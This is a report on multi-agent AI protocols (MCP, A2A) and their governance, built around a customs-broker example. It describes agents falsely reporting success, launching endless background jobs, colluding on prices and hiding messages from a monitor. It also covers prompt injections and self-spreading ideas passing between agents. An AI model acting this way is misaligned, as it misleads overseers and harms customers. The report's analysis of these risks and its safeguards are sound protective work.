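Revocation has to reach copies that people have already installed. Zenity warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories, in directories that copied them and on users' machines. Clients could check a list of revoked hashes each time they load a package. This would stop only exact copies, so clients should also be able to block a publisher or an address.

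A curated list covers the most cases in the table, but its protection depends heavily on the curators. A collection with a review step still accepted AIR's package, and the collection's stars made the package look safer. For an importer that needs a few dozen capabilities, a short internal list with pinned versions is probably the best starting point. Somebody has to maintain the list, and the importer has to prevent its agent from installing anything else. For remote services, the importer also has to limit what data the agent sends, because it cannot pin the code on someone else's server.

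## What can go wrong when no human reads the exchanges

When clerks at an importer and a broker settled a duty bill by email, a person read every message. Either clerk might have queried a duty of £4 on £10,000 of helmets, stopped replying when the thread went in circles, or telephoned if the other firm suddenly asked for a customer list. A wrong quote could be traced to the person who signed it. Agents can exchange the same messages in seconds with nobody reading them. Software, contracts or a person who steps in at chosen points then has to provide the checks that the clerks made without much thought.

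Attackers can exploit the lack of a reader, but most of the failures below can also happen when every agent and provider is honest.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. For example, two of the importer's agents might each book a container for the same helmets. In one of the report's experiments, a GPT-3.5 model had learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another had learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers built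 the clash into the training, so the figures don't show how often such clashes arise on their own. But testing either model alone would have missed the problem, because each followed a good rule.

In conflict, agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Agents for many importers might each reserve space on several ships and cancel late, so that some cargo stays in port while ships leave half empty. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. The most advanced of the 15 models tested preserved the resource in only 54% of runs.

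Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival brokers' agents working together to keep their fees high. Better models may reduce miscoordination, but they could make collusion worse, because the agents would pursue their goals more skilfully.

Some failures don't depend on the agents' goals at all. A planted instruction or an outdated tariff table can mislead partners and rivals alike.

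### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Suppose a freight agent reads a web page that contains a prompt injection and repeats the injected text in its reply to the broker's agent. The broker's agent might have ignored that text on a web page, but it may trust the same text from a partner it hired. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that this failure has no counterpart in a single-model system, because the attack exploits the trust that lets agents work together. It credits Lee and Tiwari with first demonstrating, in 2024, prompts that copy themselves between agents like a computer virus.

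*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can also persuade one another to adopt and spread an idea. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with instructions to promote an idea by private message. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans, and an automated process had refined their wording over many rounds. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the experiment.

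The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. Few ideas spread far when they had to pass through an intermediary to reach the rest of the team. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions protected them almost completely, although an attacker might find wording that gets past the warning.

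Whether an idea dies out depends on how many other agents each agent meets, as well as on how many of them adopt the idea. If an agent passes an idea on to a share *p* of the agents it meets, the idea tends to keep spreading when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. If *p* is 10%, each agent has to meet more than ten. An agent that serves thousands of customers could therefore spread an idea even if only a small share of them adopt it.

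Newer models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack reached nearly every agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while many agents on GPT-5.6 Luna were not infected. Agents often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so a filter that looks for the original text would miss many copies.

The most realistic evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher got an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that outsiders could edit. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence both.

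### Agents that confirm one another's mistakes

Agents often treat agreement as evidence, even when the agents they agree with have no independent knowledge. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics and science questions to teams of ten copies of the same small model. The agents saw one another's answers and reasoning, revised their own answers over several rounds, and then voted. In a control condition, each agent revised its answer alone.

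In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and seeing the answers of only two other agents was enough to produce strong conformity. Teams also discarded correct answers. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, with equal or lower accuracy.

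These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and no assigned roles, so the figures are weak evidence about current large models. Teams that divide the work can gain, as the financial-analysis tests in the section on handovers showed. But a simple instruction may not stop agents from conforming. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents told that they would earn a reward for being correct still switched from right to wrong answers about as often as before.

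Agents can also agree on the right answer for a bad reason. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied received a message claiming that an attacker had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly judged it a fraud, but they relied on that same account to check. If the message had been true, the attacker could have used the account to reassure them both.

If two of three agents copied their duty rate from the third, the importer has only one piece of evidence, even though all three rates match. Software can require each agent to answer before seeing the others' results and to name its source.

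### Loops and runaway costs

Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and one scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. In another test, an agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. But an agent that had to watch a folder until nothing changed stopped after about three minutes.

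The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, slightly more than two ordinary tasks used in Rai's simulated company with all tool definitions loaded. It shows how long a loop can run unnoticed, but it was cheap. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to a popular open-source agent, describes a more expensive case. A simple query that should have taken a few hundred tokens used millions and cost several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching the same full file.

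Costs can also grow faster than the number of messages, because a model may reread the whole conversation at every turn, as it does with earlier results when it calls tools one at a time. Agents can continue an exchange long after a person would have become bored. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 250 million over 1,000. Ten times as many turns therefore cost about 100 times as much, unless the software shortens the history or the provider discounts repeated input.

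### Many agents with the same blind spot

Agents that share a model or training data can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this problem from conformity, which comes from interaction. Hiding agents' answers from one another prevents only conformity.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. If *N* agents' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

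*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With models from different families, the correlation was 0.396 and ten agents were worth about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because *N*ₑ can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.396, even a thousand agents would be worth only 2.5.

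*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. Shared errors about a duty rate, which has a known answer, would point more clearly to a common source.

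It is disputed whether buying models from several companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a shared developer, architecture and model size as possible sources of similarity. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), sharing a provider did not predict the harmful correlation. Two capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. Picking models whose answers look different may not help either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that when groups of models were equally similar in how they generate text, differences in the meaning of their answers did not reduce shared failures. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore test whether the two models fail on the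 same past cases.

Agents that run on well-chosen models can still all make the same error if they share a tool. If a thousand importers' agents use one customs duty service and its table goes out of date, all of them underpay in the same week. Independent clerks would make scattered errors that the customs authority and the importers could handle one at a time.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

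Two duty services can keep prices high without exchanging a word. Suppose each earns £100 a month while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £150 that month, but its rival then cuts its own price, and both earn £60 a month from then on. Let *δ* be the value today of £1 of profit next month. Keeping the price high pays if

*δ* ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 60) = 0.56.

A patient seller therefore leaves its price alone, provided it expects its rival to notice a cut and respond.

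In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with sellers run by the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but did not know how demand worked. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
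| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Prices were also high in other experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which agents overcharged without being told to collude, and small changes to their prompts affected how much they overcharged. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark.

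All these markets were simulations with few sellers. The best evidence from a real market involves simpler software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite.

Reading the agents' messages would not reveal such collusion, because the agents have no agreement to write down. To detect it, an authority has to compare prices with costs. A standard price field in capability contracts would help buyers compare services and enforce spending limits, but it would also let sellers watch each other more closely. That could make collusion easier, since Keppo and colleagues found less of it when one seller had poorer data.

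### Goals that drift along a chain

Suppose the importer asks for the duty on 500 polycarbonate helmets, including transport in the taxable value. The broker's agent asks a specialist for the duty on 500 helmets worth £10,000, and the specialist's agent asks a data service for the rate on helmets. Each request is a reasonable summary of the last one, but the importer may end up with a duty correctly calculated on a value that excludes transport.

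Shekkizhar and colleagues found that price ceilings and approval requirements were similarly lost in delegated work. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed messages through longer chains, of up to ten handovers. The agents met in pairs, and after each meeting they kept only what they had written to files. Some ideas kept their meaning, while others changed but spread just as well. For example, a message about agents' dependence on American technology became one about their dependence on a type of processor and operating system, as the agents reworded it at each step and mixed it with their own standing instructions.

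Those messages were ideologies designed to spread, so customs orders may not change at the same rate. But the rewording that caused the changes also happens in ordinary delegation. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes another cause. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's input, the software may cut the oldest part, which often contains the limits the user set.

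The best protection is to attach the original request, unchanged, to every handover and to keep its limits in separate fields. The last agent can then compare its task with what the importer asked for. However, every subcontractor also sees the importer's full order, which the importer may not want.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A flaw also let people post under any agent's name. People may therefore have been behind some of the posts that seemed to show what agents do when left to themselves. Within days of the site's opening, these posts included debates about the agents' own consciousness, the founding of a religion based on crustaceans, and manifestos against humanity.

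Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity by looking at when the agents posted. Most agents used OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes its posting times irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

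A 44-hour shutdown provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's explanation, but it mainly shows that attentive owners reconnected their agents first, not that they wrote the posts.

The shutdown could also distort the ratio of the standard deviation to the average gap between posts. If an agent has nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours because of the shutdown, the average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12. The ratio is then 1.5, so the agent counts as human-influenced even if nobody prompted it. The calculation has to exclude the shutdown to avoid this. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than Li's finding that none of six viral topics started with a clearly autonomous agent.

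What remained was less dramatic. According to Li, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and interactions between agents were rarely mutual. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, in a pattern that suggested a bot farm. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also suggests that the site may have looked like social media but lacked sustained exchange.

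Larger studies found more structure. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 agents, and found that a few agents and posts attracted most of the activity, as in human communities. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted and enforced local norms. But the agents' owners also respond to rewards, so site-wide patterns cannot show how much of this behaviour came from the agents. Moltbook is better evidence of how hard it is to tell who is behind a message than of what agents do alone. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

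### What can restore oversight

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that society needs shared systems around AI agents as well as changes to the agents themselves. These systems would attribute actions to agents and the people or companies responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Several measures can serve these purposes, but each is incomplete when a remote agent hides its workings.

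| Measure | What it provides | What it misses behind an opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Links the messages and tasks in one job | Subtasks that the remote agent does not report |
| Tamper-evident log | Reveals later changes to a record | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Agent identifier | Connects an agent to a responsible party | Other agents that did the work |
| Spending and depth limits | Stop a job at a set cost or number of handovers | Costs and handovers that the remote agent does not count |
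| Human approval | Puts a person before an irreversible act | Acts that the remote agent takes with its own permissions |
| Automated monitor | Reads every message it receives | Private tool calls, and messages to third parties |

Tracing what happened is difficult because each layer keeps its own records. The importer's agent may call the broker's agent over A2A, and the broker's agent then calls several MCP servers through a gateway. Ghumare recommends labelling records with A2A's task and context identifiers from the start. But when the broker's agent delegates, it creates a new task with a new identifier, and only the broker knows that the two tasks are connected. The companies therefore also need to pass on a common identifier, or agree to link their records when something goes wrong.

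A tamper-evident log uses the hashes described earlier. Each entry's hash covers both the new record *r*ₙ and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

If the broker changes last month's quote, every later hash changes too. The broker could recalculate them all, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Even then, the log proves only that the broker hasn't changed the earlier records since it last gave out a hash. Those records could have been false when the broker wrote them.

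Identifiers help only if the agent presents one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find an agent's owner after an incident without a universal register. An investigator places a distinctive phrase in text that the agent reads, and the company that supplies the model searches its records for the phrase. This worked almost perfectly when the owner did not try to hide. The researchers also designed markers based on meaning, for cases where the owner filters or rewords the text. The method cannot find an owner who runs an open model on private hardware, because no vendor has records to search.

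Limits are the simplest defence against loops because they don't require judging the content of messages. If every agent delegates to three others, five levels of delegation involve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. A limit of two levels keeps the total to 13. The importer can enforce a spending limit through its own payment system, but it has to trust the broker's agent to respect a depth limit.

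Human approval works best when it is limited to a few acts that nobody can undo, such as filing a declaration, making a payment or sending out confidential data. If a person had to approve 200 requests a day at one minute each, the work would take more than three hours, and they would soon stop reading the requests. The approval screen should show the action itself as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may be wrong. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents several times reported success when the state of the system did not match their reports.

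Automated monitors can read exchanges that people have no time to read, but they may miss the same problems the agents miss if they run on similar models. Agents could also hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 to hide messages, and it got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Newer models may be better at both hiding and detecting messages. A monitor should therefore also check results, such as prices and duty totals, against outside data.

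### Auditability and confidentiality

A complete record of the helmet order would help an investigator, but it would also expose the importer's supplier and prices, the broker's other customers, and perhaps the instructions that make the broker's agent better than its rivals. If every company in the chain could read it, subcontractors could use it to bypass the broker. Logs kept for a long time are also a target for thieves and may conflict with people's rights to have personal data deleted.

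The companies can instead keep their own records and share only identifiers and hashes. In a dispute, each shows the relevant entries to the other party or an independent auditor, who checks them against the hashes. A plain hash does not protect a short record. If an entry contains only a duty rate between 0% and 20%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, a rival can hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number secret until an audit.

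Even the existence of a task can be sensitive. Ghumare recommends that servers give the same answer when a task does not exist and when the caller is not allowed to see it, since different answers would let strangers discover which tasks exist.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the case. To check a duty rate, an auditor usually needs only the source, its date and the calculation, so the broker can keep its prompts private. If an agent has leaked data or followed a planted instruction, an investigator may need the full conversation. The protocol doesn't provide a right to see that conversation, so the importer has to secure one in the contract.

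### A wrong quote after three handovers

Suppose the importer's agent asks the broker's agent for a quote. The broker's agent passes the order to a classification firm's agent, which asks a data firm's agent for the rate. The answer comes back as 2%, so the quote is £200. The correct rate is 4%, and customs later demands the other £200 and a £100 penalty.

| Company | What its own records show |
|---|---|
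| Importer | The order it sent and the £200 quote |
| Broker | The order it passed on and the 2% it received |
| Classification firm | The tariff code it chose and the 2% it received |
| Data firm | The table it used and the table's date |

The importer can see that the rate was wrong but not why, so it has to ask the broker. The broker's records show that its agent passed on the order and the rate unchanged. The classification firm's records show the right tariff code. The data firm then finds that its agent read last year's table. Even if the data firm has overwritten that table, the classification firm's copy of the reply still shows where the wrong rate entered the chain. A shared trace identifier would make each search quick, but any company that refuses to cooperate can stop the investigation.

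The customs authority will normally collect from the importer, whoever made the mistake. The importer would have owed the full £400 anyway, so its loss is the £100 penalty plus whatever it lost by pricing the helmets on a false cost. If that was £200, the importer can try to recover £300 from the broker, the only company it has a contract with. The broker can then claim from the classification firm, and that firm from the data firm. If the data firm's terms limit its liability to the few pence it charged, the classification firm may have to bear the loss. If the importer's agent had caused the error by leaving out the helmets' material, the importer would probably have to pay.

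The law on such chains is unsettled. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the person who triggered the harmful act or the company that deployed the agent, and leave the question open. A contract in which the broker guarantees the result, whichever agents it uses, can avoid much of the difficulty. The importer then only has to prove that the quote was wrong.

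Such a guarantee also affects how carefully the broker checks. Suppose one quote in a hundred is wrong, each error costs £300, and checking a quote against the official tariff costs £2 and catches every error. The check prevents an average loss of £3 per quote, so it is worth the £2. But if the broker's liability is capped at its £20 fee, an unchecked quote costs the broker only 20p on average, so it has no financial reason to check.

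## Who uses these protocols and who controls them

The wrong duty quote passed between the agents of four separate companies. It is hard to say how often real companies delegate work this way, because published figures count the organisations that endorse a protocol, the downloads of its software or the endpoints that outsiders can find, rather than the work that agents do for other organisations.

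### What the adoption figures count

The best-known figure for MCP is the number of downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building clients and servers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the SDKs had more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase during the year. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* gives 97 million a month for December 2025, which is consistent with that increase.

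Many of these downloads probably come from automated systems that fetch a fresh copy each time they test a program. A system that runs 100 tests a day makes about 3,000 downloads a month, so about 133,000 such systems could account for the total. Downloads can also understate use, because a remote server may answer millions of calls after its provider has downloaded the SDK once. Afsar found that remote-only servers overtook locally installed ones in the official registry between July and August 2026.

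*How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 3,854 MCP servers to their download records. It treats downloads as a sign of interest rather than use, and warns that they may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. Download records also miss the connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot. Anthropic says that millions of people use the 950 or more servers in Claude's directory every day. This is better evidence of routine use, but it comes from the company that runs the directory and covers only servers listed there, not tools from unknown developers that agents found themselves.

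A2A's adoption is usually reported as a number of supporters, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* puts at more than 150. A company can support a protocol without using it, but some supporters do use A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made it the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to hand work to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Celia and other phone makers' assistants so that the assistants can start messages and calls. This is a case of agents from separate companies working together, but the foundation doesn't report how many tasks they exchange.

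*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) gives a less flattering figure of five adopters among 22 AI firms. The figure comes from *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, for which Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) recorded it while studying privacy settings. Their sample was the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, xAI and DeepSeek, so not all 22 are AI firms in the narrow sense. In October 2026 they used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the companies' public documents, then checked the pages themselves.

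| Support among the 22 companies | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's own products | 16 | 5 |
| Also counting partner platforms and third-party packages | 18 | 12 |

Three of the 12 A2A cases rest on minimal evidence. The sample may also leave out business-software companies such as ServiceNow and SAP, which A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) names as users. But A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol that more than one of the 22 companies used, so its low count doesn't mean that companies prefer a rival. More likely, few large companies let their agents delegate to outsiders.

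Searches for public endpoints also suggest modest use. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 Agent Cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched hosts connected with companies that offer APIs, where cards should be more common. In July, 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers had a card. The same catalogue had 421 by September, more than the much larger search found in November, so each method must miss cards that the other finds. Both also miss cards that companies share privately. Lane found valid cards that pointed to MCP servers, so a card doesn't prove that its owner uses A2A.

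Counts of MCP endpoints vary even more. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 in May 2026, but its own searches in July confirmed only about 640 active servers. Such studies can't count company registries, which *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) excluded because outsiders cannot query them.

Practitioners' accounts are consistent with limited use across company boundaries. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends A2A but writes that it "continues to have low usage" and that advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. The cloud-data company Eon uses A2A within its own assistant. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of A2A or MCP traffic between organisations. The traffic is private and usually encrypted, so only the companies involved, or the cloud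 services that carry it, could count it.

### Whether delegation needs its own protocol

Supporters of A2A argue that a remote agent differs from a tool because its owner won't reveal how it works, and the job may take days or need further questions. In *Building the Internet of Agents*, The Information's recap of a panel, Google's Rao Surapaneni said MCP works well for a developer or department with full access to its data and tools. A2A is for work that crosses the boundaries between them. Without a shared protocol, the importer would have to agree separately with each broker on how to report progress, ask a question or cancel a job.

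Eon's experience supports part of this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon moved three specialist agents out of its assistant's main program and used A2A to avoid writing a separate interface for each. A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for somebody else to check an answer. The engineers would still choose it. But Eon controlled all the agents, so its experience is only weak evidence about delegating to agents that others control.

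Sceptics reply that companies already exchange work through ordinary web interfaces. At the same panel, Zhang of the AI company Decagon said that most coordination still used them. A broker can offer one web address for submitting an order and another for checking its progress, and a capable agent can read the instructions and write the code to use them. Since its 2026 changes, MCP can also handle long jobs and requests for more information, so a broker could offer its whole service as one tool. Kim and colleagues also found that a single agent with the necessary tools often does better than a team.

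Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*. They built the same system twice, once with each protocol. One agent turned a description in ordinary language into a software model, a second checked the model's syntax, and a third checked the model against the description. A coordinating agent sent any errors back for another attempt, up to a fixed limit. MCP was simpler to use, but the developers had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks. A2A provided these functions but made the system considerably more complex.

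This counts against using A2A for a small team with a fixed workflow. But it doesn't test the main argument for A2A, because one group built all the agents and could change both sides of every connection. When the agents belong to independent companies, the effort of adding the tenth partner matters more than the effort of adding the first.

Suppose A2A takes the importer ten days longer to set up than an ordinary web interface, but saves two days for each partner that supports it. The importer then breaks even with five such partners. If only 5 in 22 potential partners support A2A, the importer needs 22 partners to get those five. So A2A could be well designed and still not be worth adopting yet.

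A trial between separate companies could settle much of this. Several importers and brokers would do the same jobs through A2A, an MCP tool and an ordinary web interface, using the same models. The trial would measure the hours each new partner took to connect, the tasks that got lost or ran twice, and the repairs needed after one side updated its software. Traffic records would also help by showing how many jobs between companies pause for questions or approvals, or last for days. A shared task format has more value if many do, but tools are enough if nearly all jobs finish in one exchange with fixed inputs.

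Until then, it is reasonable to follow the advice in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* to start with MCP and add A2A when work passes between agents or organisations. Some projects already use both. Rijo reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards group, mainly use MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

### Who can change a specification

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250 by August 2026. Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. David Nalley, a director at Amazon's cloud business, chairs its governing board.

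The Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join, but the foundation does not write the protocols. After that review, the foundation says, "the project team keeps doing the work". *Navigating Agent AI Standards* lists the hosts of the main projects, which differ in who can make changes.

| Specification | Host | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | The project's maintainers, who review formal proposals |
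| A2A | Agentic AI Foundation | The project's technical steering committee |
| AGNTCY's formats and directory | Linux Foundation | The project's maintainers |
| ARD | A coalition of companies | The specification's authors |
| DAWN's future standards | IETF | A working group, by rough consensus |

Anyone can propose a change to MCP, and A2A's open licence lets anyone copy and alter the specification, but an altered copy is little use unless others adopt it. The foundation argues that direct competitors support A2A only because none of them controls it. Neutral hosting makes it harder for one company to close the project or rewrite it alone, but it doesn't give a small customs broker the same influence as Google, because large companies can pay staff to write proposals and attend meetings.

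People take part in the IETF as individuals, without buying a membership, and its working groups look for broad agreement instead of counting companies' votes. IETF standards are voluntary, and the IETF cannot change MCP or A2A.

Governments have mostly supported this work rather than writing their own protocols. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, and to research agents' security and identity. NIST cannot force private companies to adopt a protocol, but government buyers can require a standard in their contracts. Some public bodies take part directly, and government organisations were among the 43 members that joined the Agentic AI Foundation in one quarter of 2026.

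The maintainers of a specification still have to persuade others to update. In November, four months after MCP had removed its old opening exchange, most of the remote servers whose versions Wang and colleagues could identify still used only that exchange. MCP's rules set no date for retiring old versions, so the makers of popular clients may have more power in practice than the specification's maintainers. If Claude and ChatGPT stopped connecting to old servers, providers would have a strong reason to update them.

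### Why control of a registry is power

A specification determines how a customs broker can describe its service, but the registry operator controls whether agents find it, by deciding who may list services, which ones appear first and who is removed.

Ranking can be worth a lot of money even when every listing is accurate. Let *Q* be the number of searches a month, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the shares of agents that choose the first and second results, and *m* the provider's profit per job. Moving from second place to first is worth

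*Q*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)*m*.

With 100,000 searches, shares of 60% and 20%, and a profit of 10p per job, this comes to £4,000 a month. The operator could charge for the position or give it to its own duty service. The importer would see only the service its agent chose, not the alternatives lower down.

Several of the companies behind ARD have a commercial reason to want a role in designing search. Branscombe (2026) reports in *The protocol proliferation problem* that employees of Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face wrote ARD, and that eight other companies contributed, including Cisco, GoDaddy, Nvidia and Salesforce. Google runs a search engine and an agent registry, Cisco started AGNTCY's directory project, and GoDaddy sells the domain names that ARD uses to identify publishers. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how services are found influences which ones are easy to find. David Mooter,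 an analyst at the research firm Forrester, calls the rush to create protocols a "land grab".

None of this shows that the contributors designed ARD to favour themselves. They also have the expertise and the customers to make it work, and ARD lets anyone run a competing registry with its own ranking. The greater risk is that most agents will come with the same default search service. A provider could then get almost no customers, even with a perfect catalogue on its own domain.

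Web search has a similar history. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above rivals, and in 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine. Companies that run app stores can have even more control, because on some devices they decide what people can install. A registry's operator has the same power over clients that connect only to what the registry lists.

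France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warns that AI agents could become gateways to digital services, with power over which services are visible and how they are treated. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority released report on competition in the AI agents sector* dates the authority's report to 17 July 2026. The authority considers the risk greater when a company builds an agent into its existing services, or when one operator controls the technical standards. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a combined 84% share of AI agents. The authority's warnings concern where the market may go and are not findings that the three companies have abused their position.

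### Curators and gatekeepers

Some gatekeeping is useful because, without it, the importer's agent would have to sort through dead servers, copied names and malicious packages itself. A curator can test a service once for thousands of customers and remove it if it becomes dangerous. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, also says that integrating AI into existing services may improve quality and make transactions cheaper. A company that runs both the agent and the registry can, for instance, use failed calls to correct the listings.

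An operator can use the same powers to keep out a competitor. It might reject a rival's duty service as unsafe, or require tests that only large providers can afford. Outsiders will find it hard to tell caution from self-interest if the operator keeps its reasons secret, but publishing every detail of a security check would help attackers get around it.

A registry can reduce this conflict by separating safety decisions from ranking. It could remove malware at once, explain the removal to the provider and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. It could publish its general ranking rules, label paid positions and apply the same tests to its own services. Customers can trust such rules more easily if they can switch registries without rebuilding their agents. ARD's common search format should make switching easier, provided agent makers let users change the default registry.

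An importer can check a registry's results by sending the same request to another registry. If one omits a broker that the other ranks highly, the importer can investigate the omission and add the broker to its own approved list if the service is sound.
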